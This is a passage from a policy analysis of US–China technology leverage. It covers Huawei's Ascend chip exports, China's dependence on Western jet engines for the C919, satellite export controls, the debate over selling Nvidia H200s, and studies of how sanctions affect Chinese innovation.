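| 2025 | Buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand | Low thousands | No known sale |
| August 2026 | Egyptian government | 2,008 Ascends | Huawei's bid had no announced result |
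| September 2026 | Malaysian government | Not known | Under consideration, nothing signed |
| November 2026 | Foreign users of a data centre in China | At most about 7,500 Ascends | Operating, but the chips stay in China |
| November 2026 | Foreign customers of Huawei Cloud | Not published | Available to rent |

The 2025 talks, described in Firstpost's *Huawei eyes AI chip foothold in foreign markets*, went furthest in Saudi Arabia. In Malaysia, a deputy minister announced in May 2025 that a national AI project would use Ascend chips, but her office then retracted the remark. Huawei told Fortune that it had sold no Ascend chips there.

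The Egyptian bid is the best documented. *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Huawei offered 1,408 Ascend 950 chips for training and another 600 chips for running models, and that no Ascend export had been confirmed before then. If all 2,008 were 950s, they would match the arithmetic throughput of about 1,000 Nvidia H200s, or 300 of the newer B300s. They would be 0.13 percent of the 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The Straits Times (2026) reported in *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* that DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 Ascends in Inner Mongolia, 80 times as many as Huawei offered Egypt.

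Malaysia might buy more. Its government was leaning towards the older Ascend 910C for a project worth 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) (Deccan Chronicle, *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning*, 2026). At $20,000 per chip, the whole budget would buy about 25,000, less than 2 percent of Huawei's output for the year. Washington warned in 2025 that using the 910C anywhere could break American export rules, and no government has yet openly defied that warning (Stan, *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*, 2026).

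Renting out computing power lets Huawei reach foreign customers without shipping chips. A data centre on China's southern coast with Ascend 950DT chips opened for foreign users in November 2026, at a cost of 1 billion yuan ($150 million), according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). At $20,000 a chip, that would buy 7,500 chips if nothing were spent on buildings or cables. Huawei had also recently raised the chip's price by 60 percent, so the true number is probably much lower. On 30 November Huawei Cloud began renting Ascend 950 clusters to overseas customers, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Huawei Cloud says the system can keep a training run going for 40 days.

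Huawei exported telecoms equipment when it could make more than enough for its customers at home. It cannot meet Chinese demand for Ascend chips, so every one it sends to Egypt is one that a Chinese AI company would have bought. A small export deal may still be worthwhile to Huawei to gain a foothold. Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported that some American officials worried Huawei would lock in foreign customers first and ship larger volumes later. Huawei grew in roughly this way in telecoms, where operators find it expensive to switch suppliers once they have built a network with one company's equipment.

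Huawei can strengthen other countries' bargaining position even when it sells them nothing. When it bid in Egypt, the US State Department began assembling a rival offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. Two weeks after the bid became public, Egypt announced a $1 billion data centre using Nvidia technology (Nieuws.nl, *Egypte zet stap naar eerste AI-datacenter met Nvidia*, 2026). Egypt might have chosen Nvidia anyway, but Huawei's bid seems to have brought it more American attention.

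This weakens an argument for selling American chips abroad under strict conditions. Some US officials believe Nvidia's dominance lets Washington demand better security at foreign data centres, but a country with a credible offer from Huawei can bargain for looser terms. Huawei could currently supply only a few such countries. Malaysia may be one of them, and since November it has had another reason to consider Huawei's Ascend chips, because Nvidia now needs an American licence for most shipments of advanced AI chips there.

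## Aerospace, where dependence has lasted

China has had much less success replacing foreign suppliers in aerospace than in telecoms. Its C919 airliner entered service in 2023 with engines from an American-French company, and the Chinese engine meant to replace them will not win safety approval before 2027. Washington suspended exports of the foreign engines for about five weeks in 2025, and in 2026 it was again limiting exports of parts for the aircraft. Chinese airlines have kept ordering Western jets.

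### The C919 and its suppliers

The Commercial Aircraft Corporation of China (COMAC), a state-owned company, designed the C919 to compete with the Boeing 737 and the Airbus A320, the single-aisle jets that fly most short routes. The C919 first flew in 2017. China's aviation regulator approved it in September 2022, and it carried its first paying passengers in May 2023.

Chinese companies make most of the airframe, including the wings and fuselage. Western firms still supply the engines and the avionics, the electronics that pilots use to fly and navigate, according to Chen in *Maker of China’s C919 jet weighs supply chain weaknesses amid delivery delays*. Travel Extra's *COMAC slashes C919 delivery target by two thirds as supply chain creaks* counts 48 American suppliers, 26 European and 14 Chinese. That makes 16 percent of them Chinese, though a count of companies gives little idea of how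 much of the aircraft's value each provides. The engine, the LEAP-1C, comes from CFM International, a joint venture of GE Aerospace in the United States and Safran in France. However many of its other parts are Chinese, the C919 cannot fly without that engine, just as a chip factory cannot make chips without lithography machines.

### Why engines and avionics are hard to copy

The hardest part of a jet engine to make is the turbine just behind the combustion chamber. Hotter gas makes an engine more efficient, and in modern engines the gas is hotter than the melting point of the nickel-alloy blades it drives. The blades survive because cool air flows through tiny channels inside them and a ceramic coating slows the heat. Makers also cast each blade as a single crystal, because ordinary metal is made of many crystals and slowly pulls apart where they meet. A competitor can cut a blade open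 and measure it, but will not learn from this how to cast thousands without flaws.

China builds engines for its own fighters, but an air force can put up with frequent overhauls. An airline may want an engine to run for 20,000 hours before a major one. C919s fly about 6.5 hours a day, according to Global Times' *C919’s average daily flights per aircraft approaching Airbus A320’s level* (2026), so an engine would take more than eight years to get there:

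20,000 ÷ (6.5 × 365) = 8.4 years

Putting a new engine on more aircraft reveals rare failures sooner, but it doesn't shorten the wait to see how the engine wears over eight years. Test rigs can speed up some of the wear, but even experienced makers miss problems. In 2023 Pratt & Whitney, the other supplier of engines for the newest A320s, disclosed contaminated metal in some of its engines, and airlines had to ground hundreds of jets for inspections.

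Avionics makers face a similar problem with evidence. Regulators want a failure that could destroy the aircraft to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The 43 C919s in service in September 2026 together fly roughly 100,000 hours a year, so they would need about 10,000 years to fly a billion. Since flying can't demonstrate such a rate, a manufacturer has to persuade the regulator with detailed records of how it designed and tested each system. Established suppliers such as Honeywell and Collins Aerospace have done this many times and can build on systems that regulators have already approved.

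Foreign regulators add another delay. China's approval is enough for flights inside China, but most other countries look to the American or European regulator. European test pilots flew the C919 in Shanghai in 2026, deliberately stalled and spun it, and found "no major hardware risks" (Chen, 2026, *EU test pilots find ‘no major hardware risks’ with China’s C919 jet*). Flight tests are the third of four steps, and Chen's sources cautioned that certification was not imminent. The first C919s also had their first deep maintenance checks in 2026, which should give the Europeans data on how the structure ages. Foreign customers are waiting for the result. Malaysia Airlines is interested in the C919 but would prefer it to have Western certification (Chen, 2026, *China’s C919 on Malaysia Airlines’ radar, but Western certification preferred*).

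China may have used its airlines' Airbus orders to press Europe's safety regulator to approve the C919. NBR's *Delayed Airbus deliveries tied to Comac C919 approval* (2026) relays a claim that Airbus deliveries in China were late because Europe was slow to approve the plane. If the claim is right, it suggests that China badly wants European certification.

### The CJ-1000A

The Chinese replacement for the LEAP-1C is the CJ-1000A, made by the state-owned Aero Engine Corporation of China. It has completed most of the tests that the Chinese regulator requires, many of them on the ground or in a chamber that simulates high altitude. Industry insiders expect it to be certified in 2027 or 2028, according to *C919距离用上国产发动机，又近了一步* (于, 2026).

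Passengers will have to wait longer than that. After the engine is certified, COMAC has to test it in flight on a C919, and the regulator treats a change of engine as a major redesign. Engineers must recheck the structural loads, the airflow over the wing and how the engine works with the flight controls. The regulator also has to approve the factory's quality control. A C919 with Chinese engines would presumably need separate European approval, so progress on the engine could set back China's hopes of exporting the plane.

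The CJ-1000A's developers are aiming for 7 percent lower fuel consumption than the LEAP-1C, which would be remarkable for a country's first large civil engine. But the engine would be valuable to Beijing even if it burned more fuel than the LEAP, because a poor engine is much better than none after a cut-off. In the earlier bargaining model, it would reduce L, the extra loss from depending on imports when supply stops. 于 cites Wang Jian, a former chief engineer at China Southern Airlines' Zhuhai base, who says the engine is meant to secure supply and give airlines a choice, and need not replace imports completely.

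### Deliveries against targets

COMAC has missed its targets by a wide margin:

| Year | COMAC's target | What airlines expected | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 30 in January, 75 in March, later cut to 25 | 32 | 15 |
| 2026 | About 28 | 33 | 11 by the end of September |

The changes to the 2025 target come from The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, and Chen's *China's Airlines Expect 33 Comac C919 Deliveries In 2026* gives the airlines' expectations for 2026. The last figure in the table is calculated from COMAC's delivery totals. COMAC had delivered 35 aircraft by late March 2026, three of them that year, and 43 by the end of September, which makes 11 in the first nine months of 2026. At that pace it would deliver about 15 for the year again.

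Some finished C919s were reportedly sitting on the tarmac in early 2026 waiting for engines (South China Morning Post, *China’s C919 sees delivery delays in 2026*, 2026). CAPA's *What’s behind COMAC’s slowing pace of deliveries in 2026?* attributes a 35 percent fall in COMAC's total aircraft deliveries to trade tensions, which restricted its access to Western engines and avionics. COMAC also had a persistent shortage of workers, according to a source at the company. It probably could not have delivered the 75 aircraft it planned for 2025 even if every engine had arrived on time, since it had delivered only 17 C919s in the model's first two years.

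### The Boeing pause of April 2025

On 15 April 2025, Bloomberg reported that China had told its airlines to stop accepting Boeing jets and to suspend purchases of aircraft parts from American companies (recounted in Jones, 2025, *China halts delivery of Boeing jets*). Like the later H200 restrictions, this was a refusal of goods that the seller's government was willing to export. It lasted about a month, until the two countries agreed to cut tariffs temporarily and officials began telling airlines in the week of 12 May that deliveries could resume, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Removes Ban on Boeing Deliveries After US Trade Truce* (2025).

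The instruction may have been less formal than it sounded. India Seatrade News' *China reportedly lifts ban on Boeing deliveries* notes that sources had told Reuters they knew of no formal order. China's retaliatory tariff on American goods had reached 125 percent a few days earlier, so airlines would have had little reason to want new Boeings anyway.

Chinese airlines had the weaker position. They had 109 Boeing aircraft on order, 88 percent of them 737 MAXs, which burn 14 percent less fuel than earlier models, according to MNI's *CHINA REMOVES BAN ON BOEING DELIVERIES AFTER US TRADE TRUCE*. Without these deliveries, the airlines would have flown older planes for longer and risked losing their places in the queue. Boeing started looking for other buyers for 50 jets, according to Chapman's *Boeing’s CEO is trying to find buyers for 50 planes* (2025). It had a good chance of finding them because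 airlines elsewhere were waiting years for new aircraft. China could not easily turn to Airbus, which also had a long queue, or to COMAC, which delivered only 15 C919s that year.

A month is too short to prove that China would have given in, and the truce covered far more than aircraft. But refusing a product does little harm to the buyer only if the buyer can do without it, and China would have needed Boeing for many years.

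### The engine suspension of May to July 2025

In late May the US Commerce Department suspended the export licences of several COMAC suppliers, according to Air Data News. The suspension covered the LEAP-1C engine and the CF34, which powers COMAC's smaller C909. *GE Allowed to Resume Jet Engine Shipments to China* describes it as one of several responses to China's April restrictions on exports of rare earths and the magnets made from them. Washington restored the licences in early July as the two sides settled the rare-earth dispute.

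China's restrictions hurt much faster. Rare-earth magnets go into car motors, aircraft and weapons, and manufacturers hold small stocks of them. Shipments to Germany fell by half from March to April, and Suzuki stopped producing its Swift car, according to CSIS's *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access*. A German magnet maker warned that car factories could be idle by mid-July. Exports from China almost stopped in May. S&P Global's *Chinese exports of rare earth magnets rebound in July* (2025) found that by July the United States was importing 619 tonnes a month, slightly more than a year earlier.

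COMAC, by contrast, lost very little in five weeks. At its actual pace of 15 C919s a year, which takes 30 engines, it would have fitted about three engines in that time. Even at its target of 75 aircraft a year, it would have needed only about 14. COMAC could use whatever engines it had in stock, while carmakers were already closing production lines. For a few months, then, China could probably have held out longer than the United States and its allies.

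Over several years the comparison is less clear. COMAC would have had to stop building the C919 until the CJ-1000A was ready. American and Japanese companies would have been developing magnet supplies outside China, which also takes years. Washington could also have escalated much further, because it had left most of its aviation leverage unused. Chinese airlines fly thousands of Boeing and Airbus jets that need American parts, and a long ban on those parts would have grounded many of them.

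Each government controlled supplies the other needed, and neither could withhold them for long without being hurt in return. The suspension therefore restored normal magnet supplies to the United States but brought no lasting change in Chinese policy. It also gave Beijing another reason to fund the CJ-1000A.

### Spare parts and the Boeing order of 2026

At the next negotiation, a summit in May 2026, China tried to reduce its exposure. It committed to buying 200 Boeing jets and asked for guarantees that parts and servicing for the engines would remain available. The White House replied that maintenance was not part of the deal, according to *Boeing's 200-Jet China Order Reportedly 'Falling Apart' In Standoff Over Engine Parts* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aims to leverage US aircraft-part exports to China* reported that American officials were reluctant to give the guarantees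 because they regarded the parts as leverage for later concessions.

That autumn the Commerce Department slowed its licences for aircraft parts and limited the number going to COMAC, to stop the company building up a stockpile. Officials were also considering controls on landing gear and hydraulic fluid, according to 中财网's *美国放缓飞机零部件对华出口 贸易谈判筹码显著加强* (2026). Huawei had used a stockpile to survive its first year of sanctions, and Washington was evidently trying to keep COMAC from doing the same.

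Chinese airlines bought anyway. In November GE Aerospace signed deals worth more than $12.9 billion in China, including 202 LEAP-1A engines for China Eastern (Comoglio, 2026, *GE Aerospace Signs Record CIIE Deals Including 202 LEAP-1A Engines*). On 24 November Xiamen Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing 737 MAX 8s with a list price of $7.4 billion (AsiaOne, 2026, *China Southern orders 50 jets in Boeing's biggest China deal*). Boeing is selling them at a large discount for delivery from 2031 to 2034, and the purchase still needs Chinese approval (Ma, 2026, *Xiamen Airlines to buy 50 Boeing jets at substantial discount*). Beijing can therefore still stop most of the 200 orders if the talks over parts go badly.

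The bargaining model explains the contrast with the H200. A high chance of a cut-off, p, makes both chips and airliners less attractive, and by 2026 Beijing had seen Washington suspend both. The gain over domestic products, A, was small enough for chips that p and the value of a protected home market outweighed it for most of the H200s that companies had ordered. For airliners, A is so large that China buys even when the seller openly says it may use the parts as a weapon.

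### Satellites without American parts

A supplier's leverage can also push customers towards its competitors in friendly countries. In the 1990s American companies built most of the world's commercial communications satellites. Two of them, Hughes and Loral, helped investigate failed Chinese launches of their satellites. Congress concluded that this might have helped China's missile programme, and it moved commercial satellites onto the list of weapons that the State Department controls under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), with effect from March 1999. ITAR also covers parts, so a European satellite with a controlled American component needed an American licence, and China could not launch it without Washington's consent.

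European manufacturers responded by removing the American parts. Alcatel Space of France began marketing "ITAR-free" satellites in 2002. The Indonesian operator Indosat ordered one so that it could use a Chinese rocket, according to Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008). An executive at the Canadian component maker Com Dev told the magazine that his company had reduced its purchases from the United States because "the delays in getting licenses are unacceptable". The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry* reports that no Chinese operator ordered a satellite under American controls after 1999. Arabsat, which usually bought from Lockheed Martin, ordered two satellites from the European company Astrium in 2003, mainly because it feared licensing delays. Telesat of Canada also turned to Astrium. Alcatel's market share rose from about 10 percent in 1998 to more than 20 percent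 in 2004.

Estimates of the American loss vary. The Satellite Industry Association said the US share fell from 75 percent before the rules to 45 percent within two years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Satellite Industry Reeling Under New Export Controls* (2000). The Space Review reports a fall from an average of 83 percent to 50 percent. A 2007 study led by the US Air Force Research Laboratory found a smaller drop, from 63 percent in 1996–98 to 41 percent in 2002–05.

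Even at the time, the State Department blamed stronger competition and technical faults in American satellites as well as regulation, according to Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*. Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free*, makes a fuller case that the rules did less damage than the industry believed:

- The steepest fall came during the collapse of the dot-com boom, which bankrupted several American satellite operators.
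- The US share was back near its earlier level by 2009 and reached 69 percent in 2013, while the rules still applied.
- Manufacturers record revenue in the year of launch, often three years or more after the order, so the early figures include many satellites that customers had ordered before 1999.
- The best-selling "ITAR-free" model, the Spacebus 4000, contained American parts whose suppliers had failed to get licences. Its maker had dropped the whole range by 2013.

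The delay between order and launch makes the Satellite Industry Association's figure look particularly doubtful. If it measured revenue, rules less than two years old could not have caused most of a 30-point fall. Hoffner's evidence is weaker on what would have happened without the rules, because the share recovered to 69 percent but might otherwise have been higher. He also cites a survey in which American space companies estimated that licensing had cost them $2.35 billion in foreign sales from 2003 to 2006, though companies that want looser rules have a reason to give high estimates.

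On this evidence, the rules cost American firms nearly all their Chinese business and some orders from friendly countries, but they did not end American dominance. They also gave China a stronger reason to build its own satellites, which it later sold to Nigeria and Venezuela. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded from the satellite case that such controls delay a determined rival but rarely stop it, and that they work best when a few places control supply.

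CEPA, a Washington think tank, criticises chip controls by citing the satellite precedent and Turkey's decision to build its own drones after Washington refused to sell it American ones. The satellite comparison fits Huawei better than other foreign chipmakers. Europe already had experienced satellite manufacturers that could replace the American parts. A European or Korean firm that wanted to sell China an AI accelerator free of American technology would need a factory that uses no American equipment, and every advanced factory outside China uses some.

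### What decides how long leverage lasts

The telecoms and aerospace cases suggest five conditions that affect whether a supplier keeps its leverage. The table scores each from 1, where the condition helps the buyer escape, to 3, where it helps the supplier. The scores are rough judgements.

| Condition | Telecoms equipment | Jet engines | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of technical change | 2 | 1 | 3 |
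| Certification | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Scale of the home market | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Number of suppliers | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Tolerance for worse products | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A single condition can keep a buyer dependent, so adding up the scores would be misleading. Engine technology changes slowly, for example, which gives Chinese engineers time to catch up, but the other obstacles have kept China buying LEAP engines.

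Nvidia's chips improve so quickly that by the time Huawei matches the H200, Nvidia will be selling a chip nearly nine times as fast. This pace also means that any particular offer soon loses its appeal. The H200 was much more tempting in early 2026 than it will be once Huawei has caught up, so a supplier that wants to use an older chip as leverage has to do it soon.

No regulator has to approve an AI chip before a company uses it. ByteDance can install a batch of Ascends, run its own software on them and send them back if they perform poorly. The lack of an approval requirement helps Huawei, and Beijing's approved lists help it further by favouring domestic chips.

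China's home market for AI chips is large enough to support several domestic makers. Chinese airlines buy enough jets to keep COMAC busy, but they also fly abroad, where foreign regulators influence which jets they can use.

Washington's biggest advantage is the small number of suppliers. Shanghai Bell's foreign partner had competitors in seven countries, and China could get technology from one by threatening to buy from another. Chinese companies can choose between Nvidia and AMD, but both answer to the US government and rely on the same few suppliers.

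Buyers can tolerate a worse AI chip for some purposes, but nobody will accept an aircraft engine that fails more often, however cheap it is. A slower chip uses more electricity and makes users wait a little longer, and a company can often compensate by installing more of them. Worse chips are harder to use for training, and DeepSeek could not finish a training run on Ascend chips.

AI chips don't need certification as aircraft engines do, so China's dependence on foreign chips could end much more abruptly than its dependence on foreign engines. If CXMT learned to make high-bandwidth memory with good yields, Huawei could ship better chips within months and customers could start using them almost at once. Nvidia could lose its remaining hold on Chinese buyers in a year or two. A better CJ-1000A engine would still need years of tests, so CFM will have warning before it faces a Chinese competitor.

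## Whether to sell or withhold

If China's dependence on foreign AI chips could end within a year or two, Washington has to decide how to use its advantage while it lasts. Jensen Huang and the officials who backed H200 sales want to sell China chips somewhat below the best, to keep Chinese developers on American technology and take revenue from Huawei. Their opponents expect China to replace American chips whatever Washington does, so they think each sale gives a rival more computing power and gets the United States nothing in return.

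### The case for selling

Huang restated his position to Congress in December 2026, soon after returning to Nvidia. He accepted some limits for national security but argued that banning all sales would push China to build up its own industry, according to AsiaOne's *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). In April he had called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", Technopolis News reported.

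His best argument is that a ban helps Huawei improve its CANN software. Huawei needs outside developers to find CANN's faults, and labs with plenty of Nvidia chips have no reason to help. A ban gives some of the most skilled developers in China a reason to test it.

Sales could also take money from Chinese chipmakers. Huang valued China's AI chip market at $50 billion in 2025, about the amount that the latest phase of the country's national chip fund raised to spend over many years. Most of a chipmaker's revenue covers its costs, but some pays for the next design. Huang also told investors that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition makes them stronger abroad. This happened in telecoms, where Huawei grew in a protected market before it exported.

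White House officials reportedly had another reason, quoted in a critical letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) to the commerce secretary. They had concluded that Huawei's CloudMatrix system performed as well as a comparable Nvidia system, and that Huawei's output of Ascend 910Cs would rise to "a few million" in 2026. The first claim is roughly right about total arithmetic throughput, though Huawei's system uses far more chips. The second looks far too high compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 430,000.

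If the officials had been right, Huang's argument would have been weaker. Chinese companies with access to an equally good Huawei system would have had little reason to stay with Nvidia, so selling them H200s would not have kept them dependent on it.

The revenue argument had little force in 2026 because Huawei was selling every chip it could make. Once Huawei has chips to spare, Beijing could still reserve orders for it. Tang and Tran cite reports that officials approved some foreign chips only if the buyer also bought a minimum number of domestic ones, under a "70:30" ratio. Under such a rule, Nvidia's sales also bring orders to Chinese chipmakers.

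### The case for withholding

Saif Khan, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House and Commerce Department, is one of several former officials who argue that Beijing will replace American chips with domestic ones whether or not the United States sells them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the same case in January 2026. "We cannot get the Chinese 'addicted' to American chips," he wrote, as quoted by AsiaOne. He expects China to take many years to develop its own chips and thinks American sales would only help China in the meantime.

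Others stress what China would do with the chips. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told a House hearing that the H200 would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026) reported that Dmitri Alperovitch of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator compared selling China cutting-edge chips to selling the Soviets rockets during the moon race. *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (Feith, 2026), by another former official, defended export controls as the way to preserve America's technological and military lead.

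The argument is stronger given how Beijing rations imports. It admits chips mainly for training, which gives it the most valuable part of the computing power without the dependence that was supposed to come with it. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, argued in July that China was using this approach to gain time for a fuller move to domestic chips. In February, Tang and Tran had already described H200 imports as probably "a temporary bridge".

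The argument that Beijing will replace American chips anyway does not show that sales can't slow the process. Even if replacement is certain, Washington would gain a good deal from delaying it by five years. Withholding has also been leaky. According to Technopolis News, every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips.

Both sides have a commercial interest. Nvidia would earn money from the sales, while Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers.

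### How much sales would have to slow China

An example with invented growth rates shows what the case for selling requires. Suppose Chinese factories produce the computing power of 1.1 million H200s in 2026 and raise their output by 50 percent a year if the United States sells nothing. Suppose the United States instead sells China a million H200s a year from 2026 to 2028, and Chinese output grows more slowly as a result. Growth would have to fall to about 38 percent a year for China to have no more computing power at the end of 2030 than it would have had without the sales.

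| End of year | Total since January 2026, no sales (million H200 equivalents) | Total with sales and slower domestic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| 2027 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| 2028 | 5.2 | 7.7 |
| 2029 | 8.9 | 10.6 |
| 2030 | 14.5 | 14.5 |

China has almost 50 percent more computing power at the end of 2028 with sales than without them, but by 2030 its factories make the equivalent of 3.9 million H200s a year instead of 5.6 million. People who expect the most important advances in AI before 2029 therefore have a strong reason to withhold, while those who expect a long contest have more reason to sell.

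The example assumes that sales slow the growth of domestic output. That is unlikely while memory limits production. Sales could slow growth later if developers put off learning to use Huawei's chips, but the effect would be much smaller if Beijing guaranteed Huawei's orders.

### The chip fund and Made in China 2025

Huang's argument also depends on the claim that American bans drove China towards its own chips. But China's largest effort to make them, the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund, began in 2014, eight years before the October 2022 controls. The government-backed fund raised about 139 billion yuan in its first phase and put most of it into chip factories, and very little into companies that make chipmaking equipment. A second phase of about 204 billion yuan followed in 2019.

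Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that the Chinese government published in 2015, covered ten sectors, including semiconductors, aircraft, robots and electric vehicles. Its target was for Chinese production to meet 70 percent of domestic chip demand by the end of 2025, but domestically made chips met only about 30 percent that year. CSIS estimates that about $150 billion of public money has gone into the chip effort since 2014.

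The Chinese government wanted to develop domestic chips before the export controls began. Its spending had less effect than planned, partly because Chinese companies preferred better foreign chips and could still buy them. CSIS describes decades of official pressure to buy domestic chips, with disappointing results.

Progress then seems to have sped up. The market researcher IC Insights put China's domestic share at 12.7 percent in 2011 and 16.7 percent in 2021, a gain of 0.4 percentage points a year. A rise to 30 percent by 2025 would mean 3.3 points a year, about eight times as fast. The comparison is rough because IC Insights included chips that foreign companies made in China, and CSIS may have counted differently. Some of the acceleration would also have come without controls, since the factories the Big Fund paid for took years to build and fill.

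### Chinese factories after 2022

The best evidence that controls changed what Chinese companies did comes from chipmaking equipment. State support had been available to Chinese toolmakers since 2014, but CSIS found that they still had a small market share in 2021 because few factories wanted their machines. The Chinese share of machines installed then rose to about 35 percent in 2025, after SMIC and others could no longer rely on American ones.

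CSIS argues that the controls got Chinese customers to go along with Chinese suppliers' plans, which officials had failed to do. A factory manager who had ignored requests to buy domestic machines now had a business reason to buy them. This explanation fits the order of events better than the claim that Washington created the drive for self-reliance. Beijing had been funding the drive and setting its targets since 2014, and American controls made many customers willing to buy from Chinese suppliers after 2022.

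Beijing also replaces foreign products that Washington has not banned. In 2024 the industry ministry reportedly told Chinese telecoms operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027, although American companies could still legally sell them many of those chips. The order came after the 2022 controls, so fear of a wider ban may have prompted it. Even so, leaving a product off the control list does not protect its sales once Washington has cut off others.

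The equipment evidence is awkward for both sides. It supports Huang's view that bans create customers for Chinese suppliers, but it is about machines, and he is arguing about chips. Many who want to withhold chips also want tighter controls on machines. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called those controls crucial in June 2026, and FDD urged Congress to strengthen them. Bans on machines that China can nearly make tend to help Naura, so the case for tighter controls is strongest in lithography.

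### Export controls and Chinese innovation

Simple before-and-after comparisons can mislead. CSIS notes that China's chip output fell by 9.8 percent in 2022 after the controls, but they took effect in October, too late to explain most of a full year's fall. Economists try to avoid this problem by comparing affected firms with similar unaffected ones, a method known as difference-in-differences. If patents rise by 30 percent at sanctioned firms and by 20 percent at similar firms, only the difference of 10 percentage points is attributed to the sanctions. The method works only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the sanctions.

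The most detailed study of this kind concerns a 2007 US rule that restricted exports to China of certain goods with both civilian and military uses. Officials drafted a list of 77 products and removed 18 after a review. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, compared firms that had imported any of the 59 controlled products with firms that had imported only exempted ones.

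Researchers found that affected firms' imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5 percent in value, relative to the average before the rule. Their imports of the same goods from the whole world fell by 55.4 percent, so other foreign suppliers made up only part of the loss. Affected firms raised their spending on research and development (R&D) by 49.1 percent and their patent applications by 41.3 percent. Most of this response came from firms that the state did not own. Their domestic suppliers of the controlled goods increased related patent applications by 361 percent, but did not significantly increase other kinds. This is consistent with customers turning to Chinese suppliers after losing foreign ones.

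In choosing which products to exempt, officials considered how useful each was to the military, how much of it American firms exported, and whether China could get it elsewhere. The Chinese government had also begun a 15-year science plan in 2006 that favoured strategic technologies. That plan may explain some of the extra research, though one would then expect a stronger response from state-owned firms.

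More recent studies look at the Entity List, which Washington used against Huawei in 2019. The list was the first Trump administration's main tool for restricting chip technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. Their findings on innovation conflict. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* and *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* both found that listing increased firms' research. Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), in the World Bank paper *Technological Decoupling?*, found that it reduced the number and quality of firms' patents. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, found no increase in research spending. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) found clear damage to the firms' finances.

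| Study | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* | Manufacturers on Chinese stock exchanges | Difference-in-differences | R&D intensity up 16.58% the next year |
| *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* | Companies on Chinese stock exchanges, 2017–2022 | Difference-in-differences, with firms listed at different dates | Patent applications and R&D up |
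| Cao and colleagues | 182 sanctioned firms among about 28,000 that file patents, 2006–2021 | Difference-in-differences with matched firms | Fewer patents, of lower quality |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Firms from 2015 to 2022 | Matching with similar firms | No rise in R&D spending or intensity |
| Albertson and colleagues | Firms in Moody's Orbis database | Difference-in-differences | Revenue, employment and assets down |

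The studies may conflict partly because they measure different things. R&D intensity is usually research spending divided by revenue, so it rises when revenue falls. If a firm kept its research budget constant and lost 14 percent of its revenue, its R&D intensity would rise by about 16 percent. Since Albertson and colleagues found that listing reduces revenue, some of the 16.58 percent increase may come from lost sales.

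The World Bank paper found that the whole decline came from Chinese firms that had previously worked with American inventors, and that listing cut those collaborations. Firms with many patents of their own suffered less. Huawei had an enormous research operation before its listing, so it should have coped better than most. Studies that use only companies on stock exchanges leave Huawei out because it has never sold shares to the public.

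The studies agree more about the companies that supply the sanctioned firms. Cao and colleagues found that patenting rose modestly in fields that supply technology to sanctioned fields, but fell in fields that use the sanctioned technology. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* found that, around the listings, Chinese suppliers' shares gained 3.48 percent relative to what the market would have predicted, while American suppliers' shares lost 2.93 percent. Investors evidently expected Chinese customers to move their orders. In deciding whether to sell or withhold chips, the response of these potential replacement suppliers matters more than the average effect on sanctioned firms.

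These studies don't settle what the 2022 controls did, because the controls apply to the whole country, which leaves no unaffected group of Chinese chip companies to compare with, and most of the data end by 2022. Patents are also a poor measure of whether a factory can make good chips in quantity. Still, the studies give little support to the claim that controls reliably stimulate the firms they target, and more support to the claim that controls help Chinese suppliers.

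### What withholding costs the supplier

Controls can also weaken the country that imposes them. Crosignani, Han and colleagues found in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* that American suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including ones the controls did not target. They found no sign that the suppliers replaced the lost customers with others at home or in friendly countries.

*Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025) estimates that American firms would lose about $77 billion in chip sales in the first year of a complete break with China. Nvidia alone now earns more than that in a quarter. The paper comes from ITIF, a Washington think tank that wants controls kept to a minimum. In its model, only about $9 billion of the lost sales go to mainland Chinese firms, while South Korean firms gain $21 billion and European Union firms $15 billion. The model covers all kinds of chips, many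 of which have suppliers in several countries. China has few foreign alternatives to American AI accelerators, so a larger share of those lost orders would go to Huawei and its Chinese competitors.

Lost revenue would do lasting harm if it made American companies invent less. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* found no such effect. That finding is plausible for Nvidia, which has more orders than it can fill.

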